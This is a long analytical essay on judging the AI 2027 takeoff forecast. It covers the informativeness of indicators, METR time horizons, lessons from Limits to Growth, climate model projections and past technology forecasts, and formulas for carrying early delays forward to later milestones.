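| Indicator | Chance under fast takeoff | Chance under rival | If it happens | If it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
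|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected success | 70% | 60% | 23% | 16% | 0.7% |
| Surprising and fairly likely | 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% | 15% |
| Surprising but rare | 5% | 1% | 56% | 19% | 1.1% |

The rare event would be just as convincing as the fairly likely one, but it will probably not happen, and the reader learns almost nothing if it doesn't. The interviewers noticed that experts tended to suggest such dramatic, unlikely events.

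The study's most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. The superforecasters' estimates implied that learning the answer would remove 6.3% of their uncertainty about extinction. The figure was 1.7% for a question about growth in deep-learning revenue and 0.3% for the best of the popular questions from forecasting websites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The evidence is thin because it comes from eight people making difficult estimates very quickly, and nobody will know whether they change their minds as they predicted until the questions resolve.

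The study's other measure, the value of discrimination, is more useful for a dispute like the one over AI 2027. It estimates how much an answer would reduce the disagreement between two people. A believer at 60% and a sceptic at 10% might both raise their estimates by five points after a record benchmark score. Both would have learned something, but they would still disagree almost as much as before.

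Finding good indicators is hard for AI too. Dai and colleagues asked eight models to suggest questions whose answers would help forecast 293 prediction-market questions, and measured how far the market price moved when each suggested question was settled. The best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times.

An indicator can help predict an outcome without causing it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of an opposition party that wins an election because the economy is already bad, so that its victory predicts a bad economy. High AI revenue could similarly predict a takeoff, because very capable AI would produce both. A government that limited AI companies' revenue therefore wouldn't necessarily prevent a takeoff.

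In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt applied similar thinking to a claim much like AI 2027's. In March 2025 Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt gave this a 6% chance. He complained that Anthropic had made few predictions for the time before then, so he derived some by compressing the AI 2027 timeline to about 60% of its length, so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027.

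| Date | What Anthropic's claim would require |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers at AI companies work 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Engineers work almost 3 times as fast; AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Engineers work about 5 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |

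Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March row, so the forecasts differed widely by the middle of 2026, long before the claim's deadline. He said that if the June row came true, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. He would still have considered it unlikely after that demanding milestone, partly because he expected the last steps of automation to be slow.

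The June row was hard to grade. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them four times faster at coding on average, which is above the threshold, but Kokotajlo's estimate for leading companies in August was only two times. For task length, Greenblatt suggested halving METR's time horizon at 50% success to allow for the messiness of real work. Todd's estimate of 40 hours for Mythos would then be 20 hours, or two and a half working days. That is far short of two weeks, but more than Greenblatt expected by the end of the year.

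Halving may be much too generous. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on work inside the companies. He found that, at 80% success, estimates of METR's time horizon for the same models were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Staff may give AI harder or vaguer tasks than those in a test, so the figures don't measure quite the same thing. But Greenblatt's milestones were about real tasks inside AI companies, and Naam's data are closer to those than a test is. Even if two sides write down an indicator in advance, it won't settle their argument unless they also agree on how to measure it.

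Indicators that fail to appear deserve as much attention as those that do. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours at 50% success by August. No model came close. The horizon was doubling every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024, and he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, but not much.

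### Coding scores, revenue and research speed

Coding scores are a weak test of a fast takeoff because both sides expected them to rise, so the shortfall on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 counts only slightly against rapid progress. The gap between test results and real work is more informative, because Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that high scores wouldn't carry over to jobs. By Naam's figures, AI 2027's time horizon is 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal one. He also finds the internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implied.

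Revenue growth counts against the idea that businesses will be slow to pay for AI, but AI could be hugely profitable without ever automating research. Greenblatt, who thought powerful AI by early 2027 very unlikely, still expected AI companies to have revenue of about $100 billion a year by then. OpenAI and Anthropic reached that level roughly ten months early, but a forecaster can be that wrong about revenue and still be right about takeoff.

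The acceleration of AI research is the best test of the three because it is the mechanism that AI 2027 depends on. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside bottlenecks, such as the need for real-world data, to limit it. They acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Moderate acceleration is compatible with both views, so the test depends on how large the acceleration is and whether it keeps growing.

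Uncertain measurement weakens this evidence considerably. Suppose a large speed-up caused by AI has a 50% chance of existing by now under a fast takeoff and a 10% chance otherwise. Observing it directly would raise the reader's probability of a fast takeoff from 20% to 56%. But suppose a study has an 80% chance of reporting such a speed-up when it is real and a 30% chance when it isn't. The chance of a positive report is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 55%, under a fast takeoff, and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 35%, otherwise. The likelihood ratio falls from 5 to about 1.6, so a positive report raises the reader's probability only to 28%. METR's estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration is uncertain in this way.

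The following table puts illustrative numbers on all four observations, each starting from 20%.

| Observation | Chance under fast takeoff | Chance under rival | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified misses its 2025 target | 30% | 40% | 16% |
| AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than in tests | 30% | 50% | 13% |
| Revenue runs well ahead of the scenario | 40% | 30% | 25% |
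| A disputed study finds a large research speed-up | 55% | 35% | 28% |

If the observations were independent, a reader who used all four would end at 19%, almost exactly where they started. If the speed-up were certain, the same reader would end at about 43%. Other readers will choose different numbers, and the observations are partly related, because better models both raise revenue and help researchers. But with almost any reasonable numbers, confirming the speed-up would change the estimate more than another year of accurate benchmark forecasts would.

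METR or another outside group could get closer to confirming it by repeating the measurement at Anthropic in 2027 with the same index and separating the effect of AI from the effect of extra computing power for experiments. Both sides could state their predictions beforehand. If AI's contribution levelled off while AI took over more of the engineering, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about bottlenecks. If it kept growing without a matching rise in computing power, that would support AI 2027.

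## What earlier long-range forecasts show about timing errors

Nobody can check AI 2027's later dates yet, but the dates in several older forecasts have passed. Those forecasts, two about AI and the rest about other fields, show what an early match or delay turned out to mean.

### Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a computer model called World3 to simulate the world's population, food, industry, resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. In the "standard run", the economy keeps working as it did before 1970, grows past 2000 and collapses around the middle of the 21st century. In the "comprehensive technology" run, recycling, pollution control and higher farm yields delay the collapse by a few decades. In the "stabilized world" run, people also choose smaller families and less industrial growth, and there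 is no collapse.

Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, checked these three runs against data for 1970 to 2000. The standard run fitted best. By 2000 its industrial output per person was within 15% of the real figure and its food per person within about 5%. The technology run put health and education services 35% too high when measured by electricity use and 80% too high when measured by literacy. Turner therefore thought 30 years was enough to make some scenarios look more likely than others.

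He was right about scenarios that assume large changes from the start, such as rapid improvements in technology. But the data could not test the collapse, because growth reverses only after 2000 in every published scenario. An economist who expected growth to continue forever would also have predicted more food and industry in 2000. Some of the agreement was also luck. The standard run's population was close to the real one only because its errors on births and deaths cancelled out.

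Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, repeated the test with a revised version of World3 and data series ending between 2015 and 2020. She added a run with twice the natural resources of business as usual (the revised standard run) but otherwise identical to it. For each of ten variables, she counted the run that fitted best, or all the tied runs if there was a tie.

| | Business as usual | Double resources | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
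|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population, compared with data | −6% | −5% | −5% | −11% |
| Food per person, compared with data | −15% | −14% | −12% | −10% |
| Human welfare, compared with data | −4% | −2% | −1% | −1% |
| Variables on which it fitted best | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Later this century | Collapse from scarce resources | Collapse from pollution | Decline without collapse | Stable population, high welfare |

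The two runs that most often fit the data best hardly differ before 2020, but only one ends in collapse. Herrington warns that one more data point could change some of the results. The technology run, for instance, was the best fit for welfare only because its error in the rate of change was 40%, under her limit of 50%, while two other runs had errors of 62% and 67%.

The scenario that fit the data best in Turner's comparison is not among the best two in Herrington's. New data may explain this, but Nebel (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, points out that Turner and Herrington used different versions of the model. The book's authors had adjusted the later version to fit data up to 1990, and Herrington finds that its scenarios diverge later than the original ones did. Updating a model makes it more useful for looking ahead but worse as a test of the original forecast. The same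 applies to the models that AI 2027's authors have built since publication.

Critics also attributed a deadline to *The Limits to Growth* that it never set. Turner found them claiming that it had predicted collapse by 2000, and the United Nations Environment Programme repeated the claim in 2002. Readers could easily mistake the year in AI 2027's title for a deadline too.

### Wrong model or wrong inputs

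A predicted event can come late because the forecaster misunderstood the process, or because something that drives the process grew more slowly than assumed. Climate scientists have a way to tell these causes apart. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, the oldest from 1970, with the temperatures observed after publication. Each projection combined a climate model with an assumption about future forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other pollutants trap.

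On warming over time, ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Hausfather and colleagues then compared the warming each model produced for a given amount of forcing:

Implied warming from doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre. On this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

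The best-known case is a 1988 paper by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA. Its scenario B, which they called perhaps the most plausible of three, had about 54% more warming than occurred, and its forcing grew 27% faster than in reality. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model produced roughly 21% too much warming for each unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the observations. By this rough estimate, a little over half of the error came from the forcing assumed in the scenario.

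The next table gives skill scores, again measured against a baseline of no change.

| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| First UN climate panel report, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen 1988, scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |

The correction does not improve every forecast's score, and average skill across all 17 projections is 0.69 on both measures. Several models from the 1970s left out the time the oceans take to warm, which made them too sensitive. They also left out every pollutant except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. These errors offset each other, which is why Mitchell's projected temperatures were almost exactly right.

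The method fails for Scenario C, in which forcing stays roughly constant after 2000, while real forcing kept rising. The oceans go on warming for years after forcing stops growing, so dividing warming by forcing no longer isolates the model's physics. Hausfather and colleagues treat the method as reliable only when the assumed inputs are fairly close to the real ones.

### The same correction for an AI forecast

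For AI, the nearest equivalent of forcing is computing power. Suppose a forecast has computing power doubling three times over some period and the time horizon of AI systems doubling six times. A grader can divide the pace of the time horizon by the pace of computing power:

| | Doublings of computing power | Doublings of time horizon | Pace of time horizon | Corrected for computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
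| Forecast | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Chips arrive late | 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Chips help less than expected | 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Extra chips hide the error | 4.5 | 6 | 1 | 0.67 |

The time horizon is equally late in the second and third rows, but the implications differ. If chips arrived late, the forecaster's account of how AI improves has held up, and a better estimate of chip supply would correct the dates. If chips helped less than expected, that account is wrong and every later date is in doubt. The last row is Mitchell's case, where the date is correct but deserves less trust than it gets.

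The correction changes little for AI 2027's first year. Computing power was mostly on pace, so a chip shortage can't explain the shortfall on SWE-bench. But if the input is the size of the largest training run, it may hardly have grown, and dividing by almost no growth makes the ratio meaningless, as in scenario C. A grader therefore has to decide which kind of computing power counts before applying the correction.

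Correcting for a shortage of computing power could also excuse the error the grader is looking for, because disappointing AI could have caused the shortage. AI companies pay for chips with revenue and investment that depend on how well their AI works. Climate projections didn't have this problem, since warming had no comparable effect on emissions over the period they covered. A grader can't treat better algorithms, the other main source of AI progress, as an outside input at all, because in AI 2027 AI increasingly produces them.

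Hausfather and colleagues argue that nobody should expect climate modellers to predict emissions, which depend on politics and economic growth. AI 2027, by contrast, did predict computing power. Correcting for errors in that prediction is fair when judging whether the forecasters understand AI progress, but their dates have to be judged without the correction.

### Two earlier AI forecasts

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The AI 2027 website credits it with predicting models that reason in written steps and use more computing power when answering, American limits on chip exports, and $100 million training runs. The website also says the scenario got many things wrong. The AI 2027 authors chose these examples themselves, and the scenario's success gave them a reason to mention it.

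Its timing errors went in both directions. In the scenario, AI matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero scored in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. The scenario also predicted that AI would make propaganda much more powerful, and Kokotajlo has since said that it proved less effective than he feared. Models became able to write persuasive text, but they did less damage to public debate than expected. A grader who looked only at the abilities of language models would have missed this error, and AI 2027's chapters on public opinion and government also depend on AI's abilities leading to social effects.

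*Situational Awareness*, published by Aschenbrenner in June 2024, relied more on extending trends. It projected that computing power would grow by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and that better algorithms would add another half. A year later, Nathan Delisle's audit found this pace roughly supported, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend. At the combined rate of tenfold growth a year, that scatter means a model can appear up to six months early or late. A single model that appears half a year late is therefore weak evidence that such a trend has slowed.

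The public scorecard for the essay marks one prediction as clearly wrong. Aschenbrenner expected open models, which anyone can download, to fade as leading companies kept their algorithms secret, giving the United States a lasting advantage. In mid-2026 the Chinese open models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were about three to six months behind the best closed models and far cheaper. Some readers objected that the very best models are still closed and that investors clearly think secrecy is valuable. The scorecard's creator replied that secrecy only delays rivals if they can download nearly the same ability months later. The objection somewhat weakens the verdict of "wrong", but a gap of a few months doesn't fit the prediction that open models would fade.

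More time would not make this prediction correct, because a steady gap of a few months never becomes a lasting advantage. The error resembles AI 2027's mistake about the lead among American companies. In both forecasts, the growth trends were more accurate than the assumptions about what competitors would do, though trends are also easier to grade.

By contrast, the essay suggested that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. In March 2026 a reviewer called this the essay's clearest miss, because even a generous estimate was only $60 billion, but a commenter pointed out that mid-2026 hadn't arrived yet. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion a year in July, but no single company had done so by September.

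### How often the event is right and the date wrong

Four well-known forecasts can't show how common timing errors are. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) evaluated a large set of technology forecasts and found that events were as likely to come earlier than predicted as later. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate. Experts did best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods did best at predicting when.

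*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) followed up that study by examining forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. It collected 761 usable forecasts about technology, population, the economy and the environment from 16 documents, and established the outcomes of 435. It counted a forecast as a success if the timing error was no more than 30% of the predicted waiting time. For a prediction made in 1990 about 2000, the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. If a forecast gave a range of dates, the paper used that range instead.

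After removing 12 forecasts whose dates were wrong by more than 23 years, the team analysed 423:

| Outcome | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The event happened within the window | 152 | 36% |
| The event happened outside the window | 84 | 20% |
| The event had not happened | 187 | 44% |

More than a third of the events that happened missed the window, so being "right but late" is fairly common. Still, a forecast whose event had not happened by its date was more likely to be one of the 187. Under the same rule, AI 2027's superhuman coder would count as on time if it arrived by about October 2027, which requires a pace of at least 0.77.

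Mullins also found early and late errors about equally likely. That result leaves out the 187 events that had not happened, because their date errors can't be calculated. If the 236 events that did happen split evenly, 118 happened later than forecast. Counting all 187 as late too would bring the total to 305 of 423, or 72%. Some of those events will never occur, so 72% is too high, but any that do occur will be late. This may explain why *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on its author's reading of old predictions, reports that futurists are often too optimistic about dates.

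The success rate varied with the method:

| Method | Forecasts | Event happened | Within the window | Average date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 67% | 49% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 69% | 42% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 107 | 59% | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 50% | 31% | 6.7 years |
| Expert judgment | 58 | 33% | 17% | 10.1 years |

Here experts did worst even at predicting whether an event would happen, the opposite of what Fye and colleagues had found. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation study, so the poor result may reflect that study more than expert judgment in general. Forecasts based on trends did better than scenarios, which fits AI 2027's claim that its trend-based chapters are better grounded than the later ones.

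Forecast accuracy also depends on the subject. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why. Steady growth in computing power is a plausible reason, but it would help AI forecasts only while progress follows a steady trend.

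Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, explains why these percentages deserve caution. He commissioned the Mullins study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and concluded that one can learn little of value from such studies, because the forecasters rarely stated their confidence and nobody knows how hard their questions were. Mullins estimated that random guesses would have succeeded 21% of the time, but Muehlhauser finds that baseline unconvincing. Mullins's analysts also needed at least moderate interpretation to judge 41% of the forecasts, so some of the results depend on the judge, as Kurzweil's did.

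### Whether an early lag grows

In earlier forecasts, some delays grew, some stayed the same and some were later made up. Hansen's scenario B projected 54% too much warming, which gives it a pace multiplier of 1/1.54, or 0.65. By coincidence, AI Futures Project gave AI 2027 the same figure in February 2026. If both warming trends are treated as straight lines, the warming projected for the first ten years took over 15 years, and the warming projected for 20 years would take almost 31. The lag grows from about five years to about eleven because the projected rate was too high.

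A wrong starting point produces a constant gap instead. Turner found that the death rate in the stabilized world run of *The Limits to Growth* roughly followed the real curve, about two decades behind it. Reality was ahead of the model here, but it could also trail a forecast by a constant amount. Actual revenue lagged the forecast in *Situational Awareness*, but growth sped up and largely closed the gap within months, at least if the forecast is read as combining companies' revenue.

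The statistical studies can't show which of these is most common, because they record one predicted date for each event and the question requires several dated steps from the same forecast. Mullins found no trend in the size or direction of errors as horizons lengthened, but that finding comes from comparing different forecasts, not from following a single delay over time.

Even a good answer would transfer poorly to AI 2027, because observers in these cases never saw a technology take over the work of improving itself. World3 contains feedback loops, but the disputed turning points come after the years that Turner and Herrington could check. If AI does speed up AI research, an early shortfall could slow the research that would have made up for it, and the delay would grow faster than Hansen's. The feedback could also start late and then run quickly, adding little further delay to the last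 steps. A grader could measure the pace of Hansen's scenario over 29 years of fairly steady warming, but the takeoff in AI 2027 lasts nine months, and a pace measured beforehand may not hold once it starts.

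## Carrying an early delay forward to the later milestones

Suppose AI 2027 predicted a milestone four months after publication and it took five, roughly as the mid-2025 benchmark scores did on a generous reading. The scenario's takeoff was due in month 21, January 2027. Depending on what caused the one-month delay, the takeoff might now begin in February 2027, June 2027 or much later.

A forecaster can carry the delay forward in four ways: add the lag once, divide the whole timeline by the pace multiplier, refit a growth model to the new data, or model the feedback by which AI speeds up its own development. One formula covers the simpler cases:

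T = t + (D − s) / m

t is the number of months since publication, s is the month of the scenario that reality has reached, D is the scenario's month for the later event, and m is the pace from now on. In the example, t is 5, s is 4 and D is 21, so 17 months of the scenario remain. The methods differ mainly in how they choose m.

### Adding the lag or dividing by the pace

Adding the lag assumes that whatever caused the delay is over and that events now move at the scenario's speed. With m = 1, the takeoff begins in month 5 + 17 = 22, February 2027. Every later event is also one month late, so the formula shortens to

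T = D + lag

Dividing by the pace assumes that the slow speed so far will continue. The pace has been 4/5, or 0.8, so the takeoff begins in month 5 + 17/0.8 = 26.25, June 2027. Because the past and the future have the same pace, this formula shortens too:

T = D / m

The adjustment for a slower pace has to cover the months already gone as well as those to come. In month 5, January 2027 is 16 months away. Dividing only those 16 months by 0.8 gives month 25, which is too early because it leaves out the month by which reality already trails the scenario.

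The two methods differ more for later events. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives at the end of December 2027, month 33. Adding the lag moves this to the end of January 2028, and dividing by the pace moves it to September 2028.

Dividing also magnifies errors in the first measurement. If the early target arrived after four and a half months, the takeoff begins in March 2027, and if it arrived after five and a half, the takeoff begins at the end of August. An error of two weeks in month 4 thus grows to more than two and a half months in month 21. A pace measured over the first 16 months magnifies errors much less, because the forecaster extends it by only about a third.

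In its February 2026 grading, AI Futures Project estimated later dates by dividing the scenario's time spans by the pace of progress. It wrote that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff, which happens over 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds, with two possible starting points.

| Pace | Start, if due in January 2027 | Start, if due in March 2027 | Superintelligence, due at the end of 2027 |
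|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | March 2028 | June 2028 | November 2029 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | October 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.90 | March 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |

The scenario dates the superhuman coder to March 2027. The automated coder could come somewhat earlier, which may be why the authors' figures fit a January start better. In August 2026 they calculated that a pace of 75% would put the automated coder in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo added that 60% would mean early 2028. Changing the pace from 90% to 60% moves the date by a year, compared with two to three months for the choice of starting month.

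### Refitting a growth model

A single late target can't show whether progress is slower than the scenario assumed or merely started from a lower level. Suppose the scenario also had a target in month 8. If AI started a month behind but has since progressed at the predicted speed, it reaches this target in month 9, and adding the one-month lag gives the right date. If AI is progressing at 0.8 of the predicted speed, it reaches the target in month 10, and dividing 8 by 0.8 gives the right date. A forecaster can estimate the starting level and the speed separately by fitting a new line through all the observations.

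Refitting also allows the speed to change. Suppose progress runs at a pace of m₁ until month t₁ and at m₂ afterwards. An event that hasn't happened by t₁ then arrives in month

T = t₁ + (D − m₁t₁) / m₂

If the pace in the example stays at 0.8 until January 2027 and then falls to 0.6 because companies can't buy chips as quickly, events will have covered 16.8 months of the scenario by then. The 4.2 months left before the takeoff will take seven, so it will begin in August 2027 instead of June. Superintelligence will move from September 2028 to April 2029. The slowdown delays superintelligence more than the takeoff because more of the work leading to superintelligence comes after the change in pace.

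The published adjustment also delays the end of the takeoff more than its start. AI Futures Project expects the growth of both training compute and research staff to slow. It first set its forecasting model so that, without this slowdown, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Adding the slowdown moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, delaying its start by about half a year and its end by about a year.

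A delay can therefore cause further delay even if AI plays no part in its own development. If computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, it takes about 2.4 years to grow tenfold, but at 1.5-fold a year it takes 5.7 years. A milestone that slips from the years of fast growth into the years of slow growth will slip further. AI Futures Project gave this as one reason it might become less certain about the date if progress disappoints, since the possible dates would then spread over more years.

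### When AI speeds up its own development

The calculations so far treat progress as something that happens at a given speed. In AI 2027, AI adds to that speed once it is good enough to help with research. A simple version of this feedback needs a threshold month a, an amount of work W that remains after it, and an average speed-up u from AI's help:

T = a / m + W / (m × u)

Here m is the pace of the work people would do without AI's help. Suppose AI starts to make a difference in month 9, the beginning of 2026, and makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast on average from then until month 21. Those 12 months contain 18 months of unaided work, so a is 9 and W is 18. (The scenario's own figure of 1.5 for early 2026 covers only algorithms, so this example has stronger feedback.)

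| Unaided pace | Speed-up from AI | Takeoff begins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 throughout | 1.5, as expected | June 2027 |
| 0.8 throughout | 1.2 | October 2027 |
| 0.8 throughout | 2 | February 2027 |
| 0.8 until the threshold, then 1 | 1.5, as expected | March 2027 |

The first row must give the same date as dividing by the pace. Suppose progress at ability level x has speed m × f(x), where m is constant and f includes all the help that AI gives at that level. The time needed to reach a milestone is then the integral of 1/f(x), divided by m. This m is the same for every milestone, however strong the feedback is, so feedback alone doesn't make a delay grow more than proportionally. A delay does grow more than proportionally if AI gives less help at each level of ability than the scenario assumed, as in the second row.

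The same distinction applies during the takeoff. Let L be the time in which AI's uplift on research first doubles, and let each later doubling take b times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

L × (1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b)

With a first doubling of three months, five doublings take about eight months if b is 0.7 and 22 months if b is 1.2. Making the first doubling 25% slower adds about two months to the first total and almost six to the second. Mistaking one of these values of b for the other would change the length of the takeoff by more than a year. The events of 2025 can't be used to measure b directly, because b describes what happens after AI has taken over the research.

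### The AI Futures Model

The authors built a much fuller version of this feedback after publishing the scenario. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) links the forecast of the automated coder to the forecast of the takeoff, which AI 2027 had modelled separately. It works as a loop:

1. The forecaster supplies yearly figures for the leading company's computing power and research staff, with growth slowing in later years.
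2. The model multiplies training compute by the efficiency of the company's software. The result, effective compute, measures how much computing power an AI of the same ability would need if algorithms had not improved.
3. It extends METR's time-horizon trend as effective compute grows, until the horizon reaches the length that the forecaster thinks an automated coder needs.
4. It works out what share of coding tasks AI can do at each level below that, and adds AI's coding work to that of the human staff.
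5. It combines the coding work with computing power for experiments and with "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Together they determine how fast software improves, and better software raises effective compute in step 2.

Each software improvement is harder to find than the last, so using AI to speed up AI research doesn't automatically lead to runaway progress. After the automated coder arrives, further gains in coding help less and less because the supply of chips still limits experiments. Research taste then becomes the main source of further acceleration, so the pace of progress depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

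With the median settings, improvements in taste alone would not produce a takeoff, because each doubling of uplift would take 20% longer than the one before. But successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 takeoff model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Growth in computing power adds to this, so a takeoff can still happen when taste alone would not produce one.

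AI Futures Project admits that only some of the model's settings are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. The model also leaves out the use of AI to design and manufacture better chips, which would shorten the longer takeoffs. In August 2026, AI Futures Project corrected an earlier version that had made very short takeoffs look too likely because it ignored the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it can benefit from a better algorithm.

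### Why the shape of the time-horizon curve matters so much

Step 3 of the loop has an outsized effect on the dates. If the time horizon grows exponentially, every doubling needs the same increase in effective compute, whereas with superexponential growth each doubling needs a smaller increase than the one before. Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025 assumed superexponential growth. Changing only this assumption to exponential growth delayed his forecast for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Exponential growth with the faster doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

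The original AI 2027 model shows why. It started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, and in its superexponential version each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The formula for the takeoff's doublings applies here too, with t₁ as the first doubling time and d as the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. If d is below 1, the doublings can never take longer than t₁ / (1 − d) in total, and the horizon becomes infinite at that limit. The table leaves out any speed-up from AI's own help.

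| Each doubling, compared with the last | Months until a horizon of one working year | Months until an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15% shorter | 26 | 30 |
| 10% shorter | 34 | 45 |
| 8% shorter | 37 | 56 |
| The same | 59 | Never |
| 5% longer | 80 | Never |

After only the first few doublings, a forecaster could hardly tell these rows apart. The first three take 12.2 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and 13.5 months if they all take the same time. That six-week difference is shorter than the usual gap between one leading model and the next, but by the end it grows to more than two years.

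Superexponential growth makes the predicted date of a superhuman coder much less sensitive to the time horizon it is assumed to need. Lifland thought it would need a horizon of ten years, and a co-forecaster thought six weeks would be enough, an 80-fold difference. This moves the date by only about eight months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, but by 28 months if every doubling takes the same time. So people who accept the superexponential curve can disagree widely about what an AI must be able to do and still predict similar dates.

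Thomas Kwa built a simpler model partly because of this sensitivity. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and finds that the one controlling the shape of the time-horizon curve could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. His own model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It tracks f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and assumes that people spend all their time on the rest. Research labour then becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive, which is twice as productive at 50% automation and 100 times at 99%. The efficiency of software, S, grows at the rate

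S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where L is human labour and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find.

Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032, but it depends on a guess about how quickly better AI turns into automated work, which replaces time horizons as the source of uncertainty. He assumes that raising automation from 50% to 73% takes between a 4.5-fold and a 67-fold increase in effective compute. On the same curve, going from 50% to 99% takes between 10 and 28 doublings of effective compute. Kwa would like to test the model on earlier years, but expects that this won't be feasible because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

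### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

The most detailed criticism of the original timelines model came from titotal, a computational physicist. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* argues that the superexponential curve had little support in theory or data, though the forecasters gave it about a 40% probability. They also allowed no uncertainty in the 10% reduction, one of the most influential numbers in the model.

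titotal's most striking example concerns the point at which the horizon becomes infinite. Since that point depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction, the starting horizon makes no difference to it. An AI that could manage only tasks of a nanosecond would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

The essay also disputes the reasons for expecting doublings to get easier. The forecasters thought going from a one-week task to a one-year task might be about half as hard as going from an hour to a week, because it requires fewer new skills. titotal replied that AI learns from examples, and tutorials for short tasks are far more common than records of year-long projects. Recent fast progress could also have come from a one-time gain, such as companies beginning to train AI to act as agents. titotal fitted two different superexponential curves to METR's data, each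 with three adjustable numbers. Both fitted closely, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

In its reply, AI Futures Project accepted that its argument for superexponential growth had been underdeveloped, but said it should have given such growth more weight. Since METR measures horizons in human working time, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. This is a good argument that growth must eventually become superexponential if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't show that the change begins at horizons of minutes or hours. Lifland's intuition was that the effect would become substantial somewhere between tasks that take weeks and those that take months.

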